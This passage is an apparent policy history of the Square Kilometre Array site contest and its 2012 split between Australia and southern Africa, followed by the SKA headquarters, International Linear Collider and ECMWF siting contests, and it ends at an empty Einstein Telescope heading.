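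The committee met in Dresden in August 2006 and cut the list to Australia and southern Africa, on the advice of seven outside scientists. According to the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy, the Chinese site would have restricted the placement of the central antennas too much. Physics Today's *Four sites proposed for Square Kilometer Array telescope* (2006) places it between steep limestone hills. Argentina and Brazil lost because of the ionosphere above South America. This technical assessment was able to eliminate candidates because a government could not change the ionosphere, though it could promise better roads, as France did for ITER.

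The committee had planned to rank the candidate sites, but the agencies that would pay for the telescope objected. At a meeting at Heathrow airport in June 2005, they made clear that they needed to be involved in choosing the site. After a second meeting, in The Hague in February 2006, the committee settled for an unranked list of acceptable sites, so it did not say which of the two remaining sites was better. The chair of the agencies' group expected the negotiations that followed to leave "blood on the floor". Most people thought Australia would win, because it had an excellent site and a long record in radio astronomy.

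### Why the date slipped to 2012

Before the Heathrow meeting, the scientists had planned to choose the site in 2006. They then moved the decision to 2008, which would still have let construction begin in 2011. In August 2006 Martin Gallagher, the Australian delegate to the agencies' group, argued that 2008 was too early given how governments approve large projects. The scientists accepted 2010 that November because they had concluded that the project's site, technology and organisation depended on one another.

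In 2009 the scientists and agencies postponed the decision again, to 2012. Measurements at the two sites would not be complete in 2010, and governments wanted to discuss funding, contracts and management before they committed to a site.

The delay probably helped South Africa. Its team believed that the longer the contest lasted, the more expertise, publicity and political support it would gain. An early decision would have favoured Australia, although an Australian official had argued against deciding in 2008.

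### Who would judge the sites

The agencies began to design the selection process in earnest in October 2009. Their British chair, John Womersley, wanted the losers to feel "disappointed but not in any way cheated". The agencies and the scientists' committee, by then renamed the SKA Science and Engineering Committee, agreed to set up a joint Siting Group, chaired by Vernon Pankonin of the US National Science Foundation.

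The first draft of the group's duties had it set the criteria and possibly recommend a site. The scientists objected. They had managed the 2006 short-list successfully and knew more about the telescope than anyone else. One of them, the American astronomer Ken Kellermann, argued that because the project would have to live with the result, it should not leave the recommendation to outsiders or governments. In June 2010 the scientists got their way. Their committee would recommend a site, and a panel of independent experts would check its reasoning.

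The scientists' committee kept the job of recommending a site for less than a year. In spring 2011 the Siting Group proposed that the independent experts make the recommendation instead. It thought that the committee's members would find it hard to judge impartially after years of working together and building consensus. The committee's Australian members had already challenged the Siting Group's timetable that January. The change also removed a stage from a long process. The scientists did not strongly resist, and the agencies approved the change in May 2011. The table shows the final arrangement.

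| Body | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Siting Group | Three people from funding agencies and three from the scientists' committee | Set the timetable, criteria and weights; check that everyone followed them |
| Project office | The SKA's central staff | Organise measurements; design antenna layouts with the candidates; pass on questions |
| Expert panels and consultants | Specialists in fields such as interference, customs and power supply | Review the measurements and the candidates' answers |
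| Site Advisory Committee | Twelve scientists, business executives and science policy experts | Score the sites and recommend one |
| Board | Representatives of the funding countries | Approve the rules; advise on the final decision |
| Members of the SKA Organisation | The countries that owned the new company | Decide |

The scientists' committee kept a small part, reviewing the candidates' answers on employment and living conditions.

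### The safeguards

In the ITER assessment, three of the four parties judging the sites had candidates of their own. The SKA's funders avoided this by barring the two candidate countries from the Siting Group, whose members both candidates had to accept. The group could communicate with the candidates only through named contacts, and requests for information went through the project office. Members of the advisory committee could not discuss the site with any government. Earlier links to a candidate did not always disqualify a member, as Wim Brouw had represented Australia on a committee evaluating sites in 2002.

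The candidates agreed in April 2008 to measure interference with identical equipment, at the same time, and to accept the results as open and fair. They built the equipment together. CSIRO made the receivers, using circuit boards designed in South Africa, and the South Africans supplied the antennas and trailers. ASTRON analysed the data. The experts who reviewed the results did not know which country each set came from.

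These precautions treated both sides equally but could not make up for a lack of data. The plan was to measure at each central site for about six months. The circuit boards arrived more than a year late, and engineers then spent months stopping the trailers' own electronics from interfering with the measurements. By then Australia needed to start building antennas on its site. The campaign lasted four weeks, in August and September 2010, and was less sensitive than planned. Instruments for measuring the lower atmosphere also arrived late and ran for five months instead of a year.

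The candidates submitted their answers in September 2011. Australia, bidding with New Zealand, sent 1,134 pages. Southern Africa sent 21,328, partly because it needed documents for each of its partner countries. Both sides also included unrequested material. Australia and New Zealand proposed a different antenna layout, which they thought would cost half as much as the standard one, and Southern Africa added a consultant's report that found its own site cheaper. The advisory committee considered neither document. This kept the comparison fair but prevented the experts from examining a possible way to make the telescope much cheaper.

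### The fight over criteria

Governments had been able to reject the scores for CERN's second laboratory because they had never agreed how much each criterion should count. The Siting Group tried to settle the weights before anyone scored the SKA sites, so the argument over them came earlier.

Australia wanted to use only the factors most likely to distinguish the two sites. Preparing answers on the other factors would take time and might not change the result. The Siting Group instead kept every factor that mattered to the telescope.

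A factor on which two sites tie cannot change the winner by itself, but the winner can change if the judges drop that factor and reassign its weight. Suppose interference counts for 50% of the score, antenna layout for 30% and customs rules for 20%. Site A leads by 4 points on interference, site B leads by 6 on layout, and they tie on customs. A wins by 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.2 points. If the judges drop customs and split its weight between the other two factors in proportion to their existing weights, A's lead rises to 0.25. If they give all of it to layout, B wins by 1 point.

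Choosing the factors therefore also meant arguing about how much each should count. Schilizzi and colleagues think that Australia expected a clear advantage on a few important criteria, such as radio interference, and would have gained if these had counted for more. South Africa emphasised cost. Its science minister, Naledi Pandor, told a conference in Canada in July 2011 that cost had to be critical to all important decisions about the SKA. Her government believed that southern Africa would be cheaper.

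The dispute peaked in Rome in the spring of 2011. Both candidates complained that the Siting Group was asking for too much information on building plans and costs. Australia asked for a few weeks to study the proposed rules. South Africa opposed any delay, fearing that the candidates would use it to change the weights in their own favour. Womersley allowed two weeks, but warned that a result that depended on small changes in the weights would be worrying. Pankonin's group at first took the request to revise its work as a vote of no confidence. It considered handing the choice straight to politicians, then decided to rewrite the rules.

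The new rules gave 75% of the weight to seven scientific and technical factors, including interference, the atmosphere and the performance of the antenna layout. The other 25% went to six factors: political and financial stability, customs, law, security, employment, and working conditions. Building plans and costs had no numerical weight, and consultants would examine them separately.

The Siting Group left costs out of the score mainly because the estimates were much less certain than the scientific measurements, and because it expected the members to negotiate a host premium later, which would change what each site cost them. The estimates were uncertain partly because the project could no longer afford the independent consultants who were supposed to prepare them. The group also worried that candidates would design the cheapest telescope instead of the best one. The advisory committee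 still had to consider costs when it made its recommendation, but the rules did not specify how much weight to give them.

### The farmhouses in the Karoo

South Africa nearly lost its place in the contest because of the distance between antennas and farms. In December 2009 the project office and both candidates had agreed on guidelines for areas where antennas could not go. These areas included lakes, steep ground, and buffer zones around roads, railways and houses, where people might use equipment that caused interference.

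The planners based the zones around farms on international limits for interference from appliances, tools and vehicles. Each zone had a radius of 13.5 kilometres, so one isolated farmhouse ruled out about 570 square kilometres. The Karoo, the dry region where South Africa wanted to build, had enough farms that the planners could not produce a workable layout.

In May 2010 some people pressed Schilizzi to stop the selection, arguing that South Africa had disqualified itself. Bernie Fanaroff, who led the South African bid, disputed the method and asked for an independent review. The South Africans also feared losing the money for their own new telescope if the bid failed. The scientists' committee appointed three specialists, from France, Japan and the United States, to examine the guidelines.

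In June 2010, without waiting for the report, the funding agencies decided that both candidates would stay in the contest and that no single criterion could eliminate either before the final assessment. The planners then replaced the ban with a risk score, which rose as an antenna got closer to a farm. This let them design a layout for southern Africa, and the judges would take the extra interference into account.

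The three reviewers found the original procedure generally sound, but thought that some of its assumptions might not suit the SKA. They recommended more work on how much walls block radio waves and how high above the ground the sources would be, preferably with field measurements. The project office had no time or money for field measurements, but it did further calculations and cut the radius to 10.5 kilometres, which reduced the area of each zone by about 40%.

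The risk score was a better rule than the ban. Interference weakens gradually with distance, so an antenna 13.4 kilometres from a farm receives hardly more of it than one at 13.6. The score also applied to both countries. The advisory committee later thought the farms would make very little difference to the telescope's performance, but it had not realised that searches for brief signals from space would be much more sensitive to this interference.

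The way the agencies changed the rule is harder to defend. South Africa had accepted the guidelines, and the agencies intervened only after everyone knew which candidate would lose under them, but before the reviewers had reported. Four years earlier, Argentina and Brazil had lost their place because of a single fault. The new rule was a fair correction on technical grounds, but it also rescued South Africa's bid. Without it, Australia would have been the only candidate left, and the other members would have had much less bargaining power over the terms of hosting.

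### Two campaigns

The day after the agencies' decision, ministers from both countries attended an SKA conference in Assen, the Netherlands. The Australian speakers repeatedly argued that their site would "maximise science". Schilizzi and colleagues thought the presentations were more like an Olympic bid than part of a scientific project, and many in the audience disliked them. The South Africans emphasised international cooperation.

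Australia was confident that it had the better site and better support for such a large project. The prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand and the premier of Western Australia formally submitted the two countries' joint bid in 2011. Fanaroff and a colleague submitted southern Africa's bid.

South Africa also had powerful political support. African heads of state endorsed its bid at an African Union summit in 2010, and Fanaroff told European audiences what the telescope could do for science in developing countries. The Australian government suspected that European development aid would turn into support for South Africa's bid. It questioned an invitation for Fanaroff to speak at Oxford because his host coordinated the SKA's preparatory work. The chairs of two SKA bodies had to confirm by email that there was no cause for concern.

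Both countries promoted the scientific quality of their sites. In *South Africa’s SKA takes another step forward*, Erasmus cites the South African team's claim that the Karoo was among the quietest places on Earth. Both countries also lobbied governments that had no site of their own, including the United States government, which stayed neutral.

### Why both countries built precursors

Meanwhile, each candidate was working on its own large telescope at its proposed site. Australia's precursor, ASKAP, has 36 dishes and received about A$101 million (€60 million) in 2006 and 2007. South Africa's MeerKAT has 64 dishes and eventually cost about 2 billion rand (€150 million), almost half of it for roads, power and other infrastructure.

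The precursors gave astronomers new instruments and engineers experience with the technology. They also helped show that each country could build and run a telescope in a remote desert, but neither had to be as large as it was to show this. South Africa had first built KAT-7, a seven-dish test telescope that cost about €10 million, and considered it enough to demonstrate the Karoo's potential. In both countries the size of the precursor depended more on the money available than on a detailed scientific plan.

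Australia's leaders thought they needed ASKAP to influence the choice of site. They were in such a hurry that construction began before the design was complete, and the telescope's new type of receiver did not reach its planned performance. South Africa could take more time over MeerKAT because it already had KAT-7 to support its bid.

The large precursors also improved each country's fallback, since whichever country lost the SKA would still have a major telescope of its own. An earlier choice of site might have limited spending on the precursors, because the planners had hoped in 2007 and 2008 that the winner could then scale its precursor back. As the decision slipped, both governments kept spending. MeerKAT did not start operating until 2017, but by 2012 each country had invested heavily in a telescope that it could offer to the project or keep for itself. These investments helped persuade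 the other members to use both sites.

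## How the Square Kilometre Array was divided between two hosts in 2012

The twelve members of the SKA's Site Advisory Committee began work in September 2011, with the American radio astronomer James Moran as chair.

### How the committee scored the sites

The evidence ran to just over 30,000 pages, about 70% of it from South Africa's main submission, according to *Report and Recommendation of the SKA Site Advisory Committee (SSAC)* (Moran, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2012). Small groups of committee members studied each factor in depth and suggested a score, which the whole committee then discussed. In December the committee interviewed both bidding teams in London and voted in secret.

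For each of the 13 factors with a numerical weight, every member divided 20 points between the two sites. A score of 10–10 meant the member saw no difference. The committee averaged the twelve votes and multiplied the averages by the Siting Group's weights. The last column of the table shows the weight multiplied by the difference between the two scores.

| Factor | Weight | Australia | Southern Africa | Effect on southern Africa's lead |
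|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 21% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Measured radio interference | 9% | 7.2 | 12.8 | +0.50 |
| Legal protection of radio quiet | 9% | 10.3 | 9.7 | −0.05 |
| Long-term interference | 9% | 9.3 | 10.7 | +0.13 |
| Performance of the antenna layout | 17% | 6.0 | 14.0 | +1.36 |
| Physical conditions | 5% | 9.7 | 10.3 | +0.03 |
| Lower atmosphere | 5% | 6.1 | 13.9 | +0.39 |
| Political and financial stability | 2% | 14.5 | 5.5 | −0.18 |
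| Customs | 6% | 13.3 | 6.7 | −0.40 |
| Law | 3% | 12.9 | 7.1 | −0.17 |
| Security | 3% | 14.8 | 5.2 | −0.29 |
| Employment | 6% | 12.5 | 7.5 | −0.30 |
| Working conditions | 5% | 12.1 | 7.9 | −0.21 |

Southern Africa won by 10.40 to 9.60. It led on five of the seven technical factors, and Australia led on all six non-technical factors. The most heavily weighted factor, the ionosphere, had no effect on the result because all twelve members scored it 10–10.

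The antenna layout mattered most. A radio telescope of this kind can resolve fine detail in a given direction only if its antennas are far apart in that direction. Australia's distant stations lay mostly along an east–west line, which would have blurred images of much of the sky from north to south. The southern African stations were more evenly spread and did up to 60% better on measures of image quality. If the committee had scored the two layouts equally, Australia would have won by about 10.3 to 9.7.

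The other main reason for the recommendation was electricity, which had no numerical weight. The telescope would need about 110 megawatts around the clock. South Africa could supply most of this from its national grid, while the Australian site needed longer power lines and a lot of diesel. Power equipment would cost €331 million in Australia and €132 million in southern Africa. Power itself would cost €124 million a year in Australia and €50 million in southern Africa. At those rates, the extra cost of power in Australia would add up to the telescope's €1.5 billion construction budget in about twenty years. However, the committee warned that it expected South African electricity prices to rise sharply.

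Southern Africa also had the advantage on the other unweighted factors, which covered infrastructure, data links and total cost. On 16 February 2012 the committee unanimously recommended southern Africa, while noting that either site could host the SKA.

### How much depended on the weights

Moran and colleagues tested whether a few unusual votes had decided the result. When they removed each member's votes in turn, Australia's score stayed between 9.51 and 9.69. Deleting the most extreme votes or repeatedly sampling the votes at random made just as little difference. The members did not split into two camps, although at least one member's votes, taken alone, would have put Australia ahead.

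All these tests kept the Siting Group's weights of 75% for technical factors and 25% for the rest. When Moran presented the report to the SKA's board, he said that weights of 66% and 34% would have produced a tie. This is enough to work out how one site's lead on technical factors compared with the other's lead on the rest.

Let *d* be southern Africa's average lead on the technical factors, and *e* the amount by which it trailed on the others. At the weights that produce a tie, the two cancel out:

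0.66 × *d* = 0.34 × *e*, so *e* = 1.94 × *d*

At the actual weights, southern Africa's lead was therefore:

0.75 × *d* − 0.25 × 1.94 × *d* = about 0.27 × *d*

Southern Africa trailed on the non-technical factors by almost twice as much as it led on the technical ones, but it won because the technical factors had three times the weight. In the published scores, its technical lead was about 3.1 points and its non-technical deficit was about 6.2, which gives a weighted overall lead of 0.8.

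The six people in the Siting Group therefore had more influence on the score than any single judge. Removing one judge changed Australia's score by less than 0.1, while moving nine percentage points of weight from the technical factors to the others would have raised it by 0.4. Weights of 65:35 would have been about as easy to defend as 75:25 and would have put Australia narrowly ahead.

The Siting Group set its weights before anyone had scored the sites, so it could not have chosen them to favour a known winner. But a candidate that correctly guessed its own strengths could gain more by arguing over the weights than by persuading a judge. This helps explain the fight over the weights in Rome the year before. Even so, a tie would probably not have given Australia the telescope, because the cost factors would still have favoured southern Africa.

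### Australia's objections

The recommendation astonished the SKA's board and apparently the South Africans too. Within days, Australia and New Zealand challenged the committee's findings on interference, antenna layout and costs. South Africa asked the board to keep to the agreed process and did not dispute the findings that went against it. News of the recommendation leaked in March. Scientific American's *South Africa Wins Panel's Backing to Host Square Kilometer Array Scope* cited an unnamed source who said that the margin was extremely narrow and both sites were still in contention.

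The most serious dispute was over interference at the remote stations, up to 3,000 kilometres from the centre of the telescope. The committee had estimated it from lists of licensed transmitters within 150 kilometres of each station. This method put typical interference at 40 decibels above the acceptable threshold in southern Africa and 70 decibels above it in Australia. Decibels are logarithmic, so the estimated interference was a thousand times stronger in Australia. The committee thought measurements at four remote stations in each region supported this conclusion.

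The panel of interference experts advising the committee disagreed. It called licensing databases "notoriously inaccurate" and said that predictions based on them could not show which set of remote stations was better, so it trusted the direct measurements more. The panel described its view as preliminary because southern Africa had supplied its transmitter details late, leaving little time to study them. It gave this opinion on 19 December, ten days after the committee had voted. In January the committee looked at the late material on interference and decided by majority not to vote again.

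The committee answered the objection by recalculating the result with interference scored equally, and southern Africa still won, but by a smaller margin. Based on the published scores, giving both sites 10 on measured interference and changing nothing else would have cut the lead from 0.8 to 0.3. Lowering the technical weight from 75% to about 71% would then have put Australia ahead, so the result would have depended even more on the weights.

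Australia's complaint about the antenna layout was weaker because the layout was partly its own choice. A board member asked why the bid had not placed a station in Tasmania, which would have extended the telescope southwards. The Australian delegate replied that, at the time of the bid, nobody had confirmed that Tasmania had a suitable data link and low enough interference.

Southern Africa had also saved money by planning to put its data processor and supercomputer in the same place. The committee did not ask whether Australia could do the same. Moran's general answer was that the committee had to judge the bids as submitted, so a fault in a bid counted against the site even if engineers could easily have fixed it.

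### The board and the members, March and April 2012

The SKA Organisation's board met in Manchester on 19 March to advise the members. Before the meeting, Australian diplomats pressured other member governments, and directors from countries without a site met privately to see whether they could agree among themselves.

The board refused to reopen the assessment because doing so at one side's request might bias an independent process. The organisation said in a statement, reproduced in NBR's *RAW DATA* (2012), that it would send the recommendation to the members with a commentary. The commentary listed the disputes without settling them and encouraged members to look for ways to use what both countries had already built, since some directors feared that one country might leave. Every director supported the commentary except the Australian, who abstained on his government's instructions.

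Both candidates wrote to John Womersley, the British chair of the board, at the end of March. Australia and New Zealand repeated their complaints, and South Africa answered that the recommendation should stand. Womersley then asked the countries that were not bidding for their views before the members met in Amsterdam on 3 April.

At the meeting he proposed a working group to study splitting the array between the two sites. He reasoned that using two good sites would neither help nor harm the science much and might add 10% to the cost, but keeping every partner could bring in more than that. The main danger was that the project would break up into separate Australian and South African telescopes.

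Australia supported the study, having realised that it could not get enough European votes to win outright. One member objected that a split would change the nature of the SKA, and South Africa pointed out that earlier work had found practical difficulties with two sites. The members set up the group anyway, and Physics World reported that they wanted an "inclusive approach". The South African science minister, Naledi Pandor, said she was disappointed by the delay and asked for a decision that reflected "the best scientific outcome", according to Rhodes University's *SKA delay could end in a draw*.

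### Six weeks to study a split

The British astronomer Paul Alexander chaired the working group, which included scientists from both candidate countries. It met five times between 19 April and 17 May. The members had asked it to find a workable way to use two sites, not to assess whether two sites were better than one.

The group first considered which parts of the telescope it could separate. The SKA needed low-frequency antennas and dishes for higher frequencies. Dividing either type between continents would have damaged the science, at least in the finished telescope. The simplest plan was to put the low-frequency antennas in Australia, where the group expected less interference, and all the dishes in southern Africa. Australia's representative rejected this for the first phase because Australia wanted new dishes to add to ASKAP.

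SKA Siting Options Working Group (2012) reached separate conclusions for the two phases of construction. For Phase 2, the full telescope, the group concluded that two sites could deliver the science but offered no scientific, technical or operational advantage over one. Two sites would also cost more to build and run, and would be harder to manage. A majority of the group thought two sites might spread some risks, such as poor security or high power prices.

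Phase 1, about a tenth of the full telescope, stood to gain from the split. The original plan put 250 new dishes in one place. In South Africa, 190 new dishes plus MeerKAT's 64 would reach the required sensitivity. The other 60 could join ASKAP's 36 in Australia, with receivers that see a wide area of sky at once. The combined Australian array would survey the sky 2.7 times as fast as the South African one. If all 60 dishes went to South Africa with ordinary receivers, the South African array's survey speed would rise by only half.

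This advantage depended on receivers that engineers had not yet shown to be good and cheap enough. If the receivers failed, the group thought it would be better to put all the dishes in South Africa.

The group estimated that this version of the split would add €21–39 million to the €350 million Phase 1 budget, and €5–7 million a year in power costs. Press coverage sometimes gave a lower range, such as the €17–29 million quoted in The Conversation, which was the estimate for a different version with the Phase 1 low-frequency antennas in South Africa.

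Six weeks was too short to estimate the extra cost of the far larger Phase 2. A rough estimate from 2009 had put the extra infrastructure cost at about €200 million. Mike Garrett, a member of both the board and the working group, objected to claims that the cost would double. In *Dual site SKA1 and SKA2 implementations* (2012), he explained that each type of antenna needed its own central area even on a single site, so a split would duplicate less than people assumed.

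### The decision of 25 May

The members met again on 25 May, at Schiphol airport outside Amsterdam. Womersley had recommended a split in a paper sent out a few days earlier, and he began by asking each country for its view.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Canada | Comfortable with two sites |
| China | Preferred one site, because of cost, complexity and the years spent choosing a single host |
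| Italy | Preferred one site, but would consider two if everyone could agree |
| Netherlands | Supported two sites, which might attract more funding |
| United Kingdom | Supported two sites, to reuse infrastructure and make progress |
| Australia | Supported two sites and offered ASKAP, but wanted to postpone part of the decision on Phase 2 |
| New Zealand | Supported two sites, with the low-frequency antennas in Australia |
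| South Africa | Supported two sites, but insisted on settling both phases that day |

By then, the candidates wanted a split more than some of the neutral members did. But the candidates disagreed about a third type of antenna for Phase 2, a flat panel for middle frequencies that was still in development. If the members had postponed the decision on its location, Australia could have competed for it later, but South Africa refused to go through another site contest.

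The three bidding countries then left the room. The other five voted by a majority for the split, as Physics World reported, and gave the flat panels to southern Africa. When the bidders returned, the Australian delegation accepted the decision only after a long telephone call with its minister.

| Phase | Southern Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 190 new dishes, combined with MeerKAT's 64 | Low-frequency antennas; 60 new dishes, combined with ASKAP's 36 |
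| Phase 2 | All the dishes, about 3,000; the flat panels, if they worked | More low-frequency antennas |

The announcement, carried by ASTRON (2012), said that using both precursors would deliver more science and acknowledged that the advisory committee had preferred southern Africa. IOL reported that the committee's full report became public only that day. The organisation kept its construction target at €1.5 billion, although SpaceDaily reported that people inside the project expected two sites to cost more.

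The members formalised the decision in a resolution on 14 November 2012. They expected each country's Phase 1 instruments to work successfully before it received its share of Phase 2. All later construction also depended on design progress and funding, and the members subsequently cut back what they had promised, especially in Australia.

### Did the members betray the process?

Many people had expected South Africa to win outright, according to *Australia hails surprise super-telescope decision* (2012). Pandor, in *Square Kilometre Array site decision*, called the split "unexpected" and said her government had hoped the members would accept the committee's "unambiguous recommendation". She accepted the compromise in the interest of science. Her department had drafted a more critical speech and given it to journalists, but she and a senior South African astronomer softened it at the last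 minute. Eliseev (2012), in *The realpolitik of SKA*, wrote that South Africa may have deserved the whole project.

South Africa had good grounds for its complaint. The candidates had spent years competing to be the single host, under rules both had accepted. Southern Africa won, and the members began to study a split only after the loser had objected and lobbied their governments. The members did not ask the working group whether a split was better than a single site, and they divided Phase 2 without knowing how much more it would cost.

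But the members did not break their own rules. The committee's role was to advise, and the funders had deliberately written the criteria to avoid ruling out more than one site. A planning paper had already discussed dividing the telescope by frequency in 2009. Even the committee's instructions allowed for other arrangements, although the committee believed its job was to choose between the two bids. South Africa had also benefited when the funders made a late change and dropped the restrictions around farmhouses that would have eliminated it in 2010.

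The members defended the split mainly by arguing that the losing country might leave the project. Either country could fall back on its own precursor telescope, and the project would have lost money and expertise if it left. There is no clear evidence that Australia threatened to leave, but several directors thought its departure was a real possibility.

If they were right, the split could pay for itself. Suppose Phase 1 cost €350 million on one site and €389 million on two, the top of the working group's range. If Australia left after losing, the remaining members would need to find €350 million. With a split, they would need €389 million minus Australia's contribution, so they would save money if Australia contributed more than €39 million. If Australia would have stayed and paid the same anyway, the split cost them up to €39 million.

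In Physics Today's *Dual sites for the SKA radio telescope* (2012), Womersley also argued that the split would produce "more science for the money" because it used what the two countries had already built. The working group valued the precursors and their infrastructure at more than €300 million, almost as much as the Phase 1 budget. This figure exaggerates the benefit of having two hosts, because a telescope in South Africa alone could still have used MeerKAT. The split added only Australia's equipment and infrastructure. Australia valued these at about $220 million in its own inventory, but counted only $157 million of that as useful for Phase 1.

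Some astronomers also defended the split on scientific grounds. In The Conversation's *Splitting the SKA*, Bryan Gaensler pointed out that the telescope needed several kinds of antenna anyway, and that each continent would eventually get a full square kilometre of collecting area. These points address the fear of getting two half-sized telescopes instead of one good one, but they do not show that two sites were better than one.

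The members therefore had a reasonable case for splitting Phase 1, where a second precursor offered new science at a modest price. For Phase 2, they had little reason to split the telescope beyond wanting to keep both countries in the project. South Africa had good reason to accept. The country could not build the SKA without the other members' money, the Karoo did not have enough power for both the dishes and the low-frequency antennas, and South Africa could still expect to host most of the full telescope.

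## Contests from 2013 to 2026

### The Square Kilometre Array's headquarters

The SKA's members divided the telescope between two hosts in 2012 but still had to choose a permanent headquarters. The project's office was already at Jodrell Bank, an observatory near Manchester. In October 2014 the organisation invited bids from Britain and Italy, which had both expressed interest. Britain proposed to extend the buildings at Jodrell Bank, and Italy offered a wing of the 14th-century Carrara Castle in Padua.

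Three SKA board directors, from Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa, assessed the bids with a representative of the European Southern Observatory. Physics World's *UK and Italy vie over telescope HQ* (2015) describes their unpublished report. The panel found both bids acceptable, but rated Padua higher on five of the nine criteria and the two bids equal on the other four.

Four of Padua's advantages concerned the building and the city. The castle wing was about twice as big as the planned extension, some 150 researchers worked next door, and Italy promised a canteen and a kindergarten. The fifth advantage was money. The panel assumed that the host would pay 14% of the SKA's budget, compared with about 12% otherwise. The first phase would cost about €1 billion, so hosting would add only about €20 million to a country's share, bringing it to €140 million. Britain had pledged £100 million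 (€135 million). Italy had pledged €142 million and also promised to pay the headquarters' running costs for five years.

Britain disputed the panel's view of its finances. John Womersley, who had steered the members towards the split in 2012, still chaired the board, but he also ran the British agency that funded the project. He wrote to the board on 3 March 2015 that Britain could not accept all the findings. The British business department warned in a letter that if the headquarters moved, Britain would have to "radically re-assess participation in the project".

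Three days later the members put off the decision and asked both countries for a final bid by 20 March. The bidders had to explain how they would reduce financial, operational, and organisational or reputational risks. Giovanni Bignami, who coordinated the Italian bid, said he did not fully understand the new criteria. These criteria probably favoured Jodrell Bank, since only a move to Padua could disrupt the existing office. The SKA's director-general, Philip Diamond, denied that Britain had applied pressure and said the members had never meant to decide on the panel's report alone.

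Britain doubled its pledge to £200 million (€270 million). Italy offered €193 million, plus a possible €200 million from the European Union. The panel still preferred Padua on five criteria but now thought Britain's finances were better, according to Physics World's *UK beats Italy to host SKA headquarters*. The members voted by secret ballot on 29 April, and at least 75% of those voting chose Jodrell Bank.

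Diamond explained that each member had weighted the criteria for the headquarters as it liked. This let members prefer guaranteed money to a better building without breaking any rule. For the telescope, the Siting Group had fixed the weights in advance, and the members had still departed from the recommendation. Britain's threat to leave may have mattered as much as its money, but the ballot was secret, so it is impossible to tell. The larger pledge also gave members a respectable reason to vote for a partner they were afraid of losing.

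Bignami said the defeat would have been much easier to accept if the panel had reached the same verdict, and that Italy might leave the project. The University of Cambridge (2015) reported that the members had formally agreed only to open negotiations with the British government. That gave them a chance to secure the promised money before the deal was final.

### The International Linear Collider

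Competition from Padua had helped to double Britain's pledge within weeks. But the physicists planning the International Linear Collider had only one country interested in hosting, and it never made a firm offer. The collider would fire electrons and positrons, their antimatter counterparts, at each other in a straight tunnel, mainly to study the Higgs boson, discovered at CERN in 2012. In June 2013, an international team led by Barry Barish published the full design for a machine about 31 kilometres long.

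By then the other likely hosts had lost interest. In December 2007 the United States Congress cut most of its funding for the project, and Britain announced that month that it would stop funding it too. CERN was busy with its own collider. In October 2012 Japanese physicists proposed that their country host the machine, and physicists in Europe and America welcomed the idea.

The only contest over the site took place inside Japan. In August 2013 a committee of Japanese scientists chose the Kitakami mountains, in the north of the main island, over Sefuri in the south-west. The choice settled where the collider would go if Japan built it, but the Japanese government had not agreed to host the collider or pay for any of it.

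The government asked the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, for advice, and in September 2013 the council called a decision premature. Physicists then shortened the first stage of the machine to about 20 kilometres to save money, but it would still have cost more than ¥700 billion. In December 2018 the council again declined to support hosting, partly because nobody knew how much other countries would contribute. The science ministry said in March 2019 that it was still interested but not ready to make an offer. In February 2022 an expert panel advising the ministry thought it too early even to set up a preparatory laboratory on the assumption that Japan would host. The panel suggested setting aside the question of the site while engineers continued to develop the technology.

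Foreign governments were waiting for Japan to offer a site for the collider before they discussed funding, while Japan wanted to know about funding before it offered a site. A rival bid might have ended this deadlock. Japan would have risked losing the collider by waiting, and the other governments would have had two offers to compare. Canada's early offer of a site for ITER had that effect on Europe and Japan.

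A project can succeed with a single candidate host if that candidate is willing to commit before other countries do, as Germany was with the XFEL. But Germany, and later Sweden with the European Spallation Source, had trouble getting other countries to pay more than the minimum. Japan was therefore reasonable to be cautious about committing first to the International Linear Collider, but its caution left the project without a host.

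### The weather centre's three sites

Abraham Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard, told Physics World that dividing the SKA's headquarters would be like having "an animal with two heads". But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which uses supercomputers to produce global forecasts for 34 member and cooperating states, has spread its work over three countries. An AI safety lab would also depend mainly on computers and specialists, so the ECMWF is a closer precedent than a reactor or a telescope.

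The centre has been in Reading, west of London, since 1975. According to The Independent, it went there because the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was nearby. The Met Office moved to Exeter in 2003, but the centre stayed. By then it had staff, premises and close ties with the local university, so being near the Met Office no longer mattered much.

The centre moved its computers first, because its building in Reading was too small for future machines. It held a competition among its members to host a new data centre, and in June 2017 its council approved Italy's offer of a site in Bologna. Most of the forecasters did not have to move, because they could use the supercomputer over a network.

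Brexit led to the second contest. ECMWF ran two services for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, one monitoring the climate and the other the atmosphere. ECMWF (2020) explained that it had to move this work to a place compatible with the Union's funding rules. It therefore invited its members to bid for a new office. Brexit did not threaten its headquarters, because ECMWF is an independent intergovernmental organisation.

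*Brexit, Copernicus and Galileo* (2020), from EARSC, an association of Earth observation companies, listed nine countries expected to bid: Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. Britain also wanted the office, although it was still negotiating its future relationship with the Union. Germany submitted its proposal for Bonn on 1 October. It offered a purpose-built complex on 10,300 square metres of government land, due for completion in 2026, and temporary offices until then, according to ECMWF's *Bonn, Germany* (2020) and the centre's announcement.

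A panel of representatives from members that were not bidding assessed the proposals with outside experts. Marianne Thyrring, the head of Denmark's weather service, chaired the panel. Its criteria included finance, environmental standards and opportunities for scientific collaboration. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the panel liked that Bonn hosts United Nations agencies and is within a few hundred kilometres of several other EU countries.

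The council chose Bonn on 9 December 2020. In its announcement, the centre did not name the losing bidders or say how members voted. Germany's transport minister, Andreas Scheuer, said the contest had been exciting "up to the last second", according to the Bonn Sustainability Portal (2020). His remark is weak evidence of a close vote, because he had an interest in making the victory sound hard-won.

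Germany and Finland had also jointly offered a smaller research base in Helsinki, which the council agreed to investigate. The Helsinki base gave Finland a reason to support Bonn. Britain kept the headquarters. The day after the vote, the University of Reading welcomed a renewed British offer to build a new headquarters on its campus.

The data centre needed space and the Copernicus work needed to be in an eligible country, so the centre could hold a separate contest for each, and the council did not have to agree on all three sites at once. Britain lost about 150 posts to Bonn but kept the institution, which probably made the result easier to accept.

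ECMWF could separate its specialists from its computers more easily than from each other. It planned to move some of its core staff to Bonn as well, so that the Copernicus teams would keep working closely with the researchers who developed the forecasts. The offices in Bonn and the data centre in Bologna opened in September 2021, according to ECMWF (2021).

### The Einstein Telescope

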